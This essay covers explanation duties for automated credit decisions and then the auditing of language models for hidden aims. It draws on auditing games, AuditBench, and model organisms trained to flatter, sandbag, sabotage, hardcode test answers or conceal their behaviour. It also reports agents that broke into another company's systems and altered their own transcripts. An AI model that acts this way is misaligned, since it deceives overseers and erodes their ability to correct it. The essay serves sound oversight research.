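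The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough. The company need not disclose the algorithm itself, and the Court thought it might be enough to give the customer a counterfactual explanation of how much the result would have changed with different personal data. *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the advisory opinion that preceded the ruling, lists two further issues in the case, namely how to verify the accuracy of the information and whether it was consistent with the rating. If disclosure would reveal trade secrets, the supervisory authority or a court can examine the disputed information in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains. Someone other than the company can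 therefore check the information, but only after a dispute and one case at a time.

American rules are the most explicit about accuracy. When a lender refuses credit, its adverse-action notice must give the principal reasons, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. But the official commentary does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" would be enough. Shanklin and colleagues showed that a notice can also list accurate factors but leave out the one the applicant would most benefit from correcting. The applicant sees only the notice, while bank supervisors can examine the lender's records.

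*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, separates requirements that these laws combine. Three of its principles are relevant here: giving reasons at all, giving reasons that users understand, and giving correct reasons. The third, explanation accuracy, means that an explanation correctly reflects why the system produced an output or how the system works. A bank that told customers its network "weighs income against debts and ignores everything else" would satisfy the first two principles but violate the third if the network also used postcode.

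| Source of the duty | Who must explain | Faithfulness | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | Not mentioned | Public authorities, mainly from documents |
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | The company responsible for the automated decision or score | The procedure "actually applied" | A data protection authority or court, in a dispute |
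| US adverse-action rules | The lender | Required for the factors listed | Bank supervisors and courts |
| NIST's principles | Nobody, as they are voluntary | Required as a separate principle | Nobody in particular |

### The conflict of interest

Even a law that demanded faithfulness in plain words might not achieve much, according to Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Their argument has four premises:

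1. People usually demand explanations in situations where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A refused applicant wants grounds for contesting the decision, and the bank wants the decision to stand.
2. A complicated model allows many post-hoc explanations of the same output. They differ with the method and its settings, and each is defensible.
3. Nothing that the recipient can observe determines which of them is the right one.
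4. The provider controls the model, the method and the settings.

The provider chooses which explanation the recipient sees, and a provider with an interest in the outcome will choose one that serves that interest. People cannot rely on such an explanation to help them contest decisions, which is the purpose of the legal duty to explain.

A bank can keep an applicant from suspecting discrimination without lying, by choosing which true explanation to give her. The refused applicant would have got the loan with £4,000 more income or £5,000 less debt. Suppose an address in the next postcode would also have been enough. Only the postcode explanation gives her a reason to suspect discrimination, and the bank decides which explanation goes in the letter. Providers can also make explanations that actively mislead.

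The first premise holds in an audit, since the audited company nearly always wants a favourable result. It does not hold everywhere. An engineer who explains her own model to herself has no conflict of interest, and a bank that wants more customers gains when a refused applicant learns how to qualify.

A regulator could weaken the fourth premise by prescribing the method and the settings in advance. The bank could then no longer pick a convenient chart after seeing several. It would still choose the model, though, and models that make the same predictions can differ in their most important features. The third premise fails for statements narrow enough to test. Anyone who can query the model can confirm that £4,000 more income would have led to acceptance, whatever the bank's motives for mentioning it. The argument is therefore much stronger against "these were the reasons" than against "this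 change would have reversed the decision".

In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further, stating that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model applies the same reasoning to different groups. They imagine a bank that accepts two applicants who differ only in their protected group. Comparing the outcomes reveals no problem, but the bank's model penalises debt more heavily for one applicant and rewards income more for the other. Methods that use only inputs and outputs are indeed incapable of certifying a model's inner workings, but it would be too strong to say the same about outcomes.

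### Checking explanations against decisions

An auditor who distrusts a bank's explanations could collect a large number of them and look for contradictions. If one letter says that everyone with an income below £15,000 and debts above £5,000 is refused, and the file contains such a person whom the bank accepted, the letter is wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how much data this kind of audit needs. (Von Luxburg also co-wrote the paper on adversarial contexts.)

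They treat the model as a function *f* that accepts or refuses each applicant. A local explanation of its decision on *x* is a pair (*R*ₓ, *g*ₓ), where *R*ₓ is a region of possible applicants that contains *x*, and *g*ₓ is a simple rule meant to imitate *f* inside that region. In the letter about low incomes, the region is "income below £15,000 and debts above £5,000", and the rule is "refuse". Anchor produces explanations of this form. Gradient methods also fit if their slopes define a linear rule inside a small ball around the applicant, and LIME is similar. The results don't cover Shapley values, because it isn't clear what region or rule they describe.

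The local loss of an explanation is the share of applicants in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision:

*L*(*x*) = Pr[*g*ₓ(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x′*) | *x′* is in *R*ₓ].

Here *x′* is a random applicant from the population. If 200 applicants fall in the region and the bank accepted 20 of them, the local loss of the rule "refuse" is about 0.1.

To judge all the explanations together, the auditor picks the largest tolerable local loss, γ, and asks how many explanations reach or exceed it. This share is the explainability loss:

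*L*_γ = Pr[*L*(*x*) ≥ γ].

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this to an average because an average can be low even when some explanations are very bad. An average local loss of 0.01 could mean that every explanation is wrong for 1% of its region, or that 1% of applicants receive explanations that are wrong everywhere. With γ = 0.05, the explainability loss is 0 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

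The size of the regions matters most. The local mass of an explanation is the share of the population inside its region, and the locality λ is the smallest local mass of any applicant's explanation. If a region contains only the applicant, the local loss is zero, but the explanation only repeats the decision. At the other extreme, a rule that worked for the whole population could replace the model.

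In the audit, *n* random applicants are drawn from the population. The auditor sees their applications, the decisions and the explanations, and has to estimate *L*_γ. The estimate counts as accurate if it lies between

*L*_γ₍₁₊ε₁₎ − ε₂ and *L*_γ₍₁₋ε₁₎ + ε₂.

So ε₁ allows some slack in the cut-off γ, and ε₂ allows some error in the share.

### How much data the audit needs

The main theorem is a lower bound. Take any auditing procedure, any locality λ and nearly any population, and write ε for the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. Then there is a model, with explanations of that locality, for which the procedure gives an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time whenever

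*n* ≤ *c*₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − *c*₁ε)),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. (The theorem assumes that ε is below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and λ is less than ε₂².) For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. The explanations in the proof are as simple as the one in the letter: a range for each feature and a single decision.

In their proof, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg build two sets of models. About half the explanations are bad in one set, and the share in the other is just enough higher that no single estimate can be accurate for both. They arrange the models so that seeing only a few applicants from a region gives an auditor no information about which set the audited model came from. Combining such observations from thousands of regions therefore gives no information either.

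They also prove an upper bound, using a procedure that splits the applicants into two halves. The auditor takes each explanation from the first half, finds the people in the second half who fall in its region, and counts how often the rule is wrong for them. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this needs at most

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

applicants. With γ = 0.1, ε₁ = 0.2 and ε₂ = 0.05, the expression equals 400 + 2,500/λ. If every region contains at least 5% of the population, it comes to about 50,000, which a large bank's records could supply. If some region contains only one applicant in a billion, it comes to 2.5 trillion.

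Regions easily become that small when explanations restrict many features. If the features are independent and a region covers half the population on each of *d* features, it contains only 1/2ᵈ of the population. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which linear explanations do even worse. Their data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that applies a linear rule within a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of the data. Within a large ball, the spheres curve too much for a linear rule to separate the classes accurately.

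The table shows how many out of a million sampled cases would fall in one such region on average.

| Number of features | Region covering half the population on each feature | Largest accurate ball in the sphere example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 333,333 |
| 5 | 31,250 | 12,346 |
| 10 | 977 | 51 |
| 20 | about 1 | 0.0009 |

With twenty features, an auditor with a million cases would usually find nobody to compare with the person in the sphere example. The constants in the proof of the lower bound imply that audits with up to about 84,000 cases can fail when ε = 0.01 and the locality is 3⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to twenty features. With forty features, audits with up to about 51 trillion cases can fail.

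An explanation's coverage depends on how many features it restricts, not on how many the model has. A rule that restricts only income and debts, and includes half the population on each, covers 250,000 people in a million even if the application form has twenty fields. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchor can provide auditable explanations for tabular data with few features. They expect the worst difficulties with images, where a map of the important pixels in one picture would hardly apply to any other.

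The lower bound is also a worst-case result. For every auditor, there is some model and set of explanations on which the auditor fails, but the bound doesn't show that this would happen with a typical bank's model and explanations. Because λ is the smallest mass of any region, a few people with unusual applications can make it tiny even when most explanations are easy to check.

Passing the audit would not prove that the explanations are trustworthy either. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call a low explainability loss necessary but not sufficient for trust, because rules can match the decisions and still mislead in other ways. For example, "Refuse if income is below £15,000" may match the decision for everyone it covers, even though most of them were refused because of their postcode. They conclude that groups of users who pool their letters, even with an organisation to coordinate them, can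 never guarantee that a company's explanations are trustworthy.

### Explanations that shorten an audit

In that framework, the auditor cannot choose the applicants and doesn't trust the explanations. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) studied an auditor who can do both. The auditor invents applicants and sends them to the company, which truthfully returns a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor and the company agree on the explanation method in advance, and the auditor knows what type of model the company uses.

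The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to some feature, such as postcode. A pair of applicants who differ only in postcode is responsive if the model accepts one and refuses the other. The model is sensitive to postcode if any responsive pair exists. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If at least 5% of all pairs are responsive, testing 59 pairs (118 queries) gives at least a 95% chance of finding one.

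For a linear classifier, a counterfactual explanation reduces this to one query. Here the counterfactual is the nearest possible applicant who would get the opposite decision. Suppose the bank accepts an applicant when

3 × income − 4 × debts + 0 × postcode + *b*

is positive, with all features on comparable scales, and suppose the sum for some applicant is −10. The shortest way to the boundary follows the weights (3, −4, 0), so the change is 10 × (3, −4, 0)/25 = (1.2, −1.6, 0). Income rises, debts fall and postcode stays the same, which shows that its weight is zero. If the weight were 1, the change would be 10 × (3, −4, 1)/26, or about (1.2, −1.5, 0.4), and postcode would move too. One truthful answer therefore settles the question for every possible applicant.

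This depends on the model being linear. A neural network's decision boundary can change direction, so the nearest counterfactual for one applicant might leave postcode unchanged even though postcode decides the outcome for another.

Anchor explanations have no such guarantee. Yadav and colleagues show that an anchor can be accurate and still give the auditor no information beyond the decision itself. If a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, multiplying every feature of an applicant by the same positive number never changes the decision. An anchor containing only these multiples is accurate, but the auditor could have inferred it from the decision alone. With these worst-case anchors, their auditor needs about as many queries as it would without explanations.

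Typical anchors did better in experiments. Yadav and colleagues drew a box of fixed size around each query and gave the auditor up to 30 extra points from each box, labelled with the same decision. On census income data, the auditor then needed less than half as many queries to learn the model's weights to a given accuracy. But the researchers weren't trying to obstruct the auditor when they chose these anchors. A bank that wanted to reveal as little as possible could choose truthful anchors closer to the worst case.

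For decision trees, the explanation was the path of questions that led to the decision. In the worst case, the auditor would have to explore the whole tree, but this rarely happened. On credit-default data, for instance, the auditor needed on average 54 queries with explanations and 905 with random testing to find out that a tree with 1,030 nodes used the applicant's sex.

Yadav and colleagues then stop assuming that the company is honest. If it answers all the queries with a model other than the one it actually uses, no auditor can detect this from the answers alone. If the decisions are genuine but the explanations might not be, the auditor can test an anchor by sampling *n* applicants from its region and comparing their decisions with the rule. The chance that the measured accuracy is off by Δ or more is at most 2exp(−2Δ²*n*). To be within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor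 needs 738 applicants for a single anchor. That is more than six times the number of queries that random testing needed to find a feature to which 5% of pairs respond. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend ignoring anchors when the company is likely to lie.

An auditor can check with one query whether the altered applicant in a counterfactual gets the opposite decision. Showing that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, and for some types of model it is computationally intractable. The one-query audit of linear models requires this second check, although a refused applicant can use the counterfactual without it.

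All of this applies only to properties that a model's outputs determine. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output for every input either both have it or both lack it. Sensitivity to postcode meets this definition. Two networks can give identical outputs even if only one of them internally estimates ethnicity, so making that estimate is not a testable property.

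### Access, proofs and readable models

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the only way forward is to give the auditor more access to the model, perhaps including its parameters or training data, but they leave open how much access is necessary. Letting the auditor choose inputs already solves much of the problem they describe. An auditor who doubts a letter can invent 738 applicants inside its region instead of waiting for that many to appear among millions of real ones, but must judge what realistic applicants in that region look like. The auditor can also produce explanations independently, so that the bank no longer chooses the method and settings. With the weights, the auditor could go beyond testable properties and look for an estimate of ethnicity inside the network.

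Even with access to a model, an auditor might be given a different one from the one the bank uses. To check, the auditor can compare the supplied model's outputs with the decisions applicants received. If the two models disagreed on 1% of applicants, the chance of finding no mismatch in 1,000 random cases would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The cases have to come from the applicants or another independent source, because the bank could otherwise supply only cases that match.

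Verified computation addresses the same weakness with cryptography. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes its model's weights without revealing them. With each decision it provides a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm, without seeing the weights, that the committed model produced this output from this application. Yadav and colleagues suggest such proofs for audits of confidential models and leave the details to future work. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea to explanations, using versions of LIME adapted to these proofs.

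A proof of this kind shows that the bank followed a stated procedure, but not that the procedure gives a good explanation. A correctly computed LIME score with a badly chosen neighbourhood would pass, so someone other than the bank would have to choose the settings beforehand. Proofs also take much more computation than running the model, so they are more practical for a small loan network than for a large language model.

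The third remedy is to use an inherently interpretable model, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. If the bank publishes a three-rule list, applicants can work out what their own decisions should be and notice if the bank departs from the rules. Such models leave little room for competing accounts of how they work, but explaining a decision can still involve a choice. In a linear model, the "main reason" for a refusal depends on which applicant is used for comparison, although anyone can recalculate it with a different one.

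| Remedy | Is the examined model the one in use? | Who chooses the explanation? | What the bank reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for an auditor | Needs a separate check | The auditor | The model, to the auditor |
| Verified computation | Proved for each decision | The bank, unless a regulator fixes the method | A commitment and proofs |
| Inherently interpretable model | Applicants can check their own decisions | Mostly settled by the model's form | The whole rule, if published |

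Any of the three approaches could work for checking a claim that a loan model ignores postcode. Checking a denial that a network infers ethnicity requires white-box access or replacing the network with a readable model. Language models have no readable substitute, so white-box access is the main option for them.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that explaining their models exposes valuable property. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet gave only limited explanations and invoked trade-secret protection, according to the intellectual-property firm Inventa. The concern has a basis, because a competitor can learn as much from a detailed explanation as an auditor can. In the linear example, the nearest counterfactual reveals the direction of the boundary and a point on it, which together determine the complete rule for accepting and refusing applicants. One letter to one customer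 would therefore reveal the whole model. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the tension between the company's wish to keep its model confidential and an efficient auditor's need to learn part of it.

This is a good argument against sending the nearest counterfactual to every customer, but a weaker one against showing the model to an auditor who is bound to secrecy. The CJEU's solution makes the same distinction by letting the authority or court see information that may be withheld from the customer. Antunes (2025), in *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*, argues that because of the ruling, laws that let trade secrets automatically block disclosure need to be revised.

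Security is a more serious objection for the developers of leading language models, because stolen weights could be used to cause harm and nobody could take them back. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors analyse a model without being able to copy its weights, which meets much of this concern but doesn't settle what the auditors may publish. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

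The mathematician Chiodo thinks that a proposal that begins by reserving this right has already failed as a safety measure. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Both also worry that evaluators who share an office with the company's staff would find it harder to criticise them. Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a report that described an unfixed security flaw in detail could help attackers. But the proposal is weak because it lets the audited company decide what counts as proprietary. In the Austrian case, an authority or a court decides. In an AI audit, an independent reviewer who saw the full report could do so, and the published version could state how much the company had removed and why.

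## Auditing language models with interpretability tools

An auditor with white-box access to a language model needs to know whether the available tools would find a hidden aim if the model had one. Researchers test this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. Ordinary models are unsuitable for this test because nobody knows for certain what aims they have.

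### Hiding a behaviour for auditors to find

In an auditing game, one group trains a behaviour into a model and confirms that the model shows it in the intended circumstances. A second group, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates with a fixed set of tools and limited time, then reports what it thinks is wrong. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the report. If some investigators have a particular tool and others don't, the difference in their scores estimates how much the tool helps.

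Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known game with human auditors in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective, to exploit biases in reward models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later planted the same kind of objective. Four teams investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

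Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that the successful teams used. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active. The game showed that people can use an autoencoder in a successful audit, but it could not show how much the autoencoder added, because the same teams could also search the training data. Such searches made natural language autoencoders redundant in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test. An outside auditor who gets the weights but no training data should not expect those three teams' success rate.

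The game also included no harmless models, so the auditors could not raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that included harmless models, and the auditors wrongly flagged all three in its first phase.

Auditing games with human auditors are hard to repeat, since people who have learned the answer cannot play again. A language model acting as the auditor can start afresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents. One of them, developed for the pre-release assessment of Claude 4, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models.

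### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to compare auditing tools on 56 models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictitious assistant and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving people who work at Anthropic only positive feedback.

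Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour. They trained each model on either 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant behaving this way or 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, and half the models learned this more thoroughly than the others.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in twelve of the thirteen configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a classifier counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in all.

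Seven of the extra tools were black-box. Three of these changed how the agent obtained text from the model. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, it continues an answer whose opening words the agent chose. Three more were versions of these in which a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and returned all the results. The seventh supplied summaries from Petri, a program that runs test conversations automatically.

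The other five tools were white-box:

- A sparse autoencoder listed the active features at each token.
- The logit lens converted activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would favour if they came from the last layer.
- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described them in words.
- Two steering tools added a fixed vector to the activations while the model answered. One vector pushed towards honesty, and the other towards the kind of answer that prefilling draws out.

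These are the overall success rates for most of the configurations:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The best three tools were all black-box. White-box tools helped on one class of models and did harm on others:

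| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average effect of the five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less thorough | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Less thorough | Roughly none, at about 34% |
| Documents | More thorough | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations | More thorough | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

Across the four classes, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. Without it, these figures imply a success rate between 38% and 39% for the other four white-box tools, about three percentage points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the second steering tool were the strongest of the four, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any class.

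The last class in the table was the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone on this class, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The helper-assisted tools lost most of their advantage. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest class, but the models in that class had learned their behaviour from documents, and text completion prompts a model to produce similar documents. A developer's real model may have learned an unwanted behaviour without being trained on any description of it.

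Averages also hide cases in which a particular tool greatly improved the agent's success rate. One group of models was sceptical about AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about policy. Other tools led to success more often, with 14 successful runs for activation oracles and 15 for each of two of the helper-assisted tools.

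No white-box tool helped with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. User sampling with a helper revealed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. When the model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies.

### Why informative tools did not help the agent

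Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's output directly to a language model and asked whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's success rate in investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent prefilled the model's response, it often used words that the model would probably have started with anyway.

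Noisy tools also distracted the agent from better strategies. With chat alone, it recognised the models that care strongly about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries, it did so in only 37, because it pursued suspicions from the summaries and asked the model only about a third as many questions. The summaries did help with models that defer to users who are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 of 64. Similarly, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued those instead.

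Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that stored the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. The agent can also misinterpret evidence in plain text. When another model grew more and more peppy during a conversation, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy.

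These explanations matter for how an audit report describes a tool. Someone who already knew the fault established that "the autoencoder contains a feature related to the fault." This doesn't mean that an auditor without that knowledge would have found the fault.

### Whether better investigators would use the tools better

Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and there is some reason to expect today's best models, which are far more capable, to do better with the same tools. The helper-assisted tools raised the agent's success rate from about 35% to between 52% and 58% by generating better inputs for it, without giving it any new kind of access. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

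But a better investigator would also ask better questions in ordinary chat. Its success rate with chat alone would rise, so the extra benefit of interpretability could grow or shrink. Running AuditBench again with a stronger agent would help settle this, if researchers compared the gains from each tool as well as the success rates. A stronger agent may not help with the hardest class, where tools of every kind failed, because it can't use evidence that a tool's output doesn't contain.

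An experiment with a human investigator supports the view that skill matters. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a light version of Anthropic's own pre-release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but had not learned to hide it. The other two were harmless. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs.

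The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and scores would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

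That audit used only behavioural methods, so it provides no evidence about interpretability tools. It does show that the tool-to-agent gap also occurs with behavioural methods. An auditor who receives only a summary, whether of conversations or of activations, can miss something obvious in the underlying material.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

All these results concern behaviours that researchers put in deliberately. AuditBench's models are narrow fine-tunes, which are finished models trained further on material about one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training could be more spread out and harder to find.

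Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects a tool's ability to find a model's quirk. They used seven methods to train small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the quirk therefore could not be due mainly to the quirk's strength.

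Results differed greatly between training methods. In the most realistic method, Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the preference data that the base model's developer had used in its later training. This method gave nearly the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering on every quirk. They also made 96 more models by training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. Activation oracles led to a correct answer 16.3% of the time on these copies, compared with 41.1% on models trained directly.

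The tools generally worked better when they could compare a model's activations with those of the model it came from. If unwanted behaviour emerged somewhere in months of training, there may be no earlier version of the model that differs only in that behaviour. An audit that relies on such a comparison should name the reference model.

This suggests that success rates on planted behaviours are too optimistic, but other evidence suggests they may be too pessimistic. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training in a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. In one published set of 80 models, ordinary chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and the reasoning text scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means indistinguishable from the original. When they retrained these models with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to reveal more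 of the hidden rule in those that recovered more of their general ability. Testing a tool on a damaged model can therefore make it look less effective than it would on a healthy one.

Wang and colleagues then built models with a bias that a medical system might acquire, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made the audit less successful on a bias about patients' age. The link between realism and how much of the bias showed in a model's activations also varied. Among models with the racial bias, those that kept more medical knowledge revealed more of it, but among models with a gender bias, those that kept better chat skills revealed less.

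The best predictor of audit success without white-box tools was whether the model mentioned the patient's race, sex or age in its written reasoning when it gave the biased answer (correlation 0.79). Interpretability tools can help most when the written reasoning omits the cause of the answer, so results from a test set with many models that state their bias will understate the tools' value.

Researchers also train many model organisms to hide their behaviour, while a natural fault may show openly in ordinary use. Natural faults may be harder to find because they are diffuse, or easier because they aren't concealed, so a success rate from AuditBench could overstate or understate success on a new model. But if a developer says that its autoencoder would have revealed any hidden aim, AuditBench's results on known aims are good evidence that this is false.

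### What a finding or a clean result is worth

To interpret an audit's result, an auditor needs two rates for the method. The detection rate *d* is how often it flags a model that has a hidden aim, and the false-alarm rate *f* is how often it flags one that doesn't. AuditBench gives a rough idea of the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. It also allows ten guesses, so an agent that always includes "flatters the user" will sometimes be right without evidence. Running the same agent on the original Llama model as a control would show how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours by chance.

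If *p* is the probability of a hidden aim before the audit, then

probability after a finding = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

probability after a clean result = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of models have a hidden aim, and that an auditing method detects half of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden aim, and the method flags 50 of those. It also flags 45 of the 900 without one. Since 50 of the 95 flagged models have a hidden aim, a flag raises the probability of one from 10% to about 53%. Of the 905 models that pass, 50 have a hidden aim, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 5.5%.

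| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Probability after a finding | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 53% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |

Reducing false alarms makes a finding much more convincing but hardly strengthens a clean result, which depends mainly on the detection rate. If the detection rate were 22%, the average on AuditBench's hardest class, a clean result would leave the probability of a hidden aim at 8.3%. A company that wants to claim its model has no hidden aim therefore needs to report the detection rate for aims that a model conceals.

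A second tool can add a lot of evidence if its errors are independent of the first tool's. If it has the same assumed rates of 50% and 5%, the probability of a hidden aim rises to about 92% when both tools flag the model and falls to about 3% when neither does. But two tools that read the same layer of the same network are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and in the extreme case the second adds nothing. Ordinary behaviour, training data and experiments on the model are better sources of independent evidence than another reading of the same activations.

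### How developers use the tools now

Anthropic uses interpretability before release, after incidents and while its models are in use. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with natural language autoencoders was done before release. Lindsey gives reasons for doing more of this work. One concern is that chains of thought will become less informative, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic also has more misconduct by its models to explain, including attacks on real people and computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

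Investigating a known incident is easier than searching generally for hidden aims. The investigators already know what the model did, which prompt it was responding to and roughly which tokens to examine. They want to know how the model represented its situation, or which part of the context led to its action. Success in such an investigation is evidence that a tool is useful, but it doesn't establish how often the tool would have revealed the problem before anyone had seen it.

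Some investigations make no use of a model's internals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, then spent six days at OpenAI. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from the agents' message board, and could not query the main model. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report. The agents had looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a good reason to want evidence the agents did not write. But Henry concedes that the interpretability tools for studying such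 an episode are young, and cites Google DeepMind's view that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long reasoning.

The most recent use is monitoring. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are built on tools for translating activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about the whole field. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

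Rare events are especially hard to monitor. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that 10 conversations in a million involve serious misconduct, and that a monitor catches half of them and raises a false alarm on one harmless conversation in 1,000. Only 5 of its roughly 1,005 alarms would be correct. Such a monitor could still select conversations for closer review, as long as something else determines what is done about them.

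Auditors look for corroborating evidence, some of it from the model's behaviour, because no single reading of the activations is trustworthy. In AuditBench's successful cases, the agent treated a feature or a description as a suggestion and then asked the model questions to test it. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the researcher found one clearly misleading report by a harmless model, looked for further examples of sabotage and could not confirm any, so the model stayed below the 50% mark.

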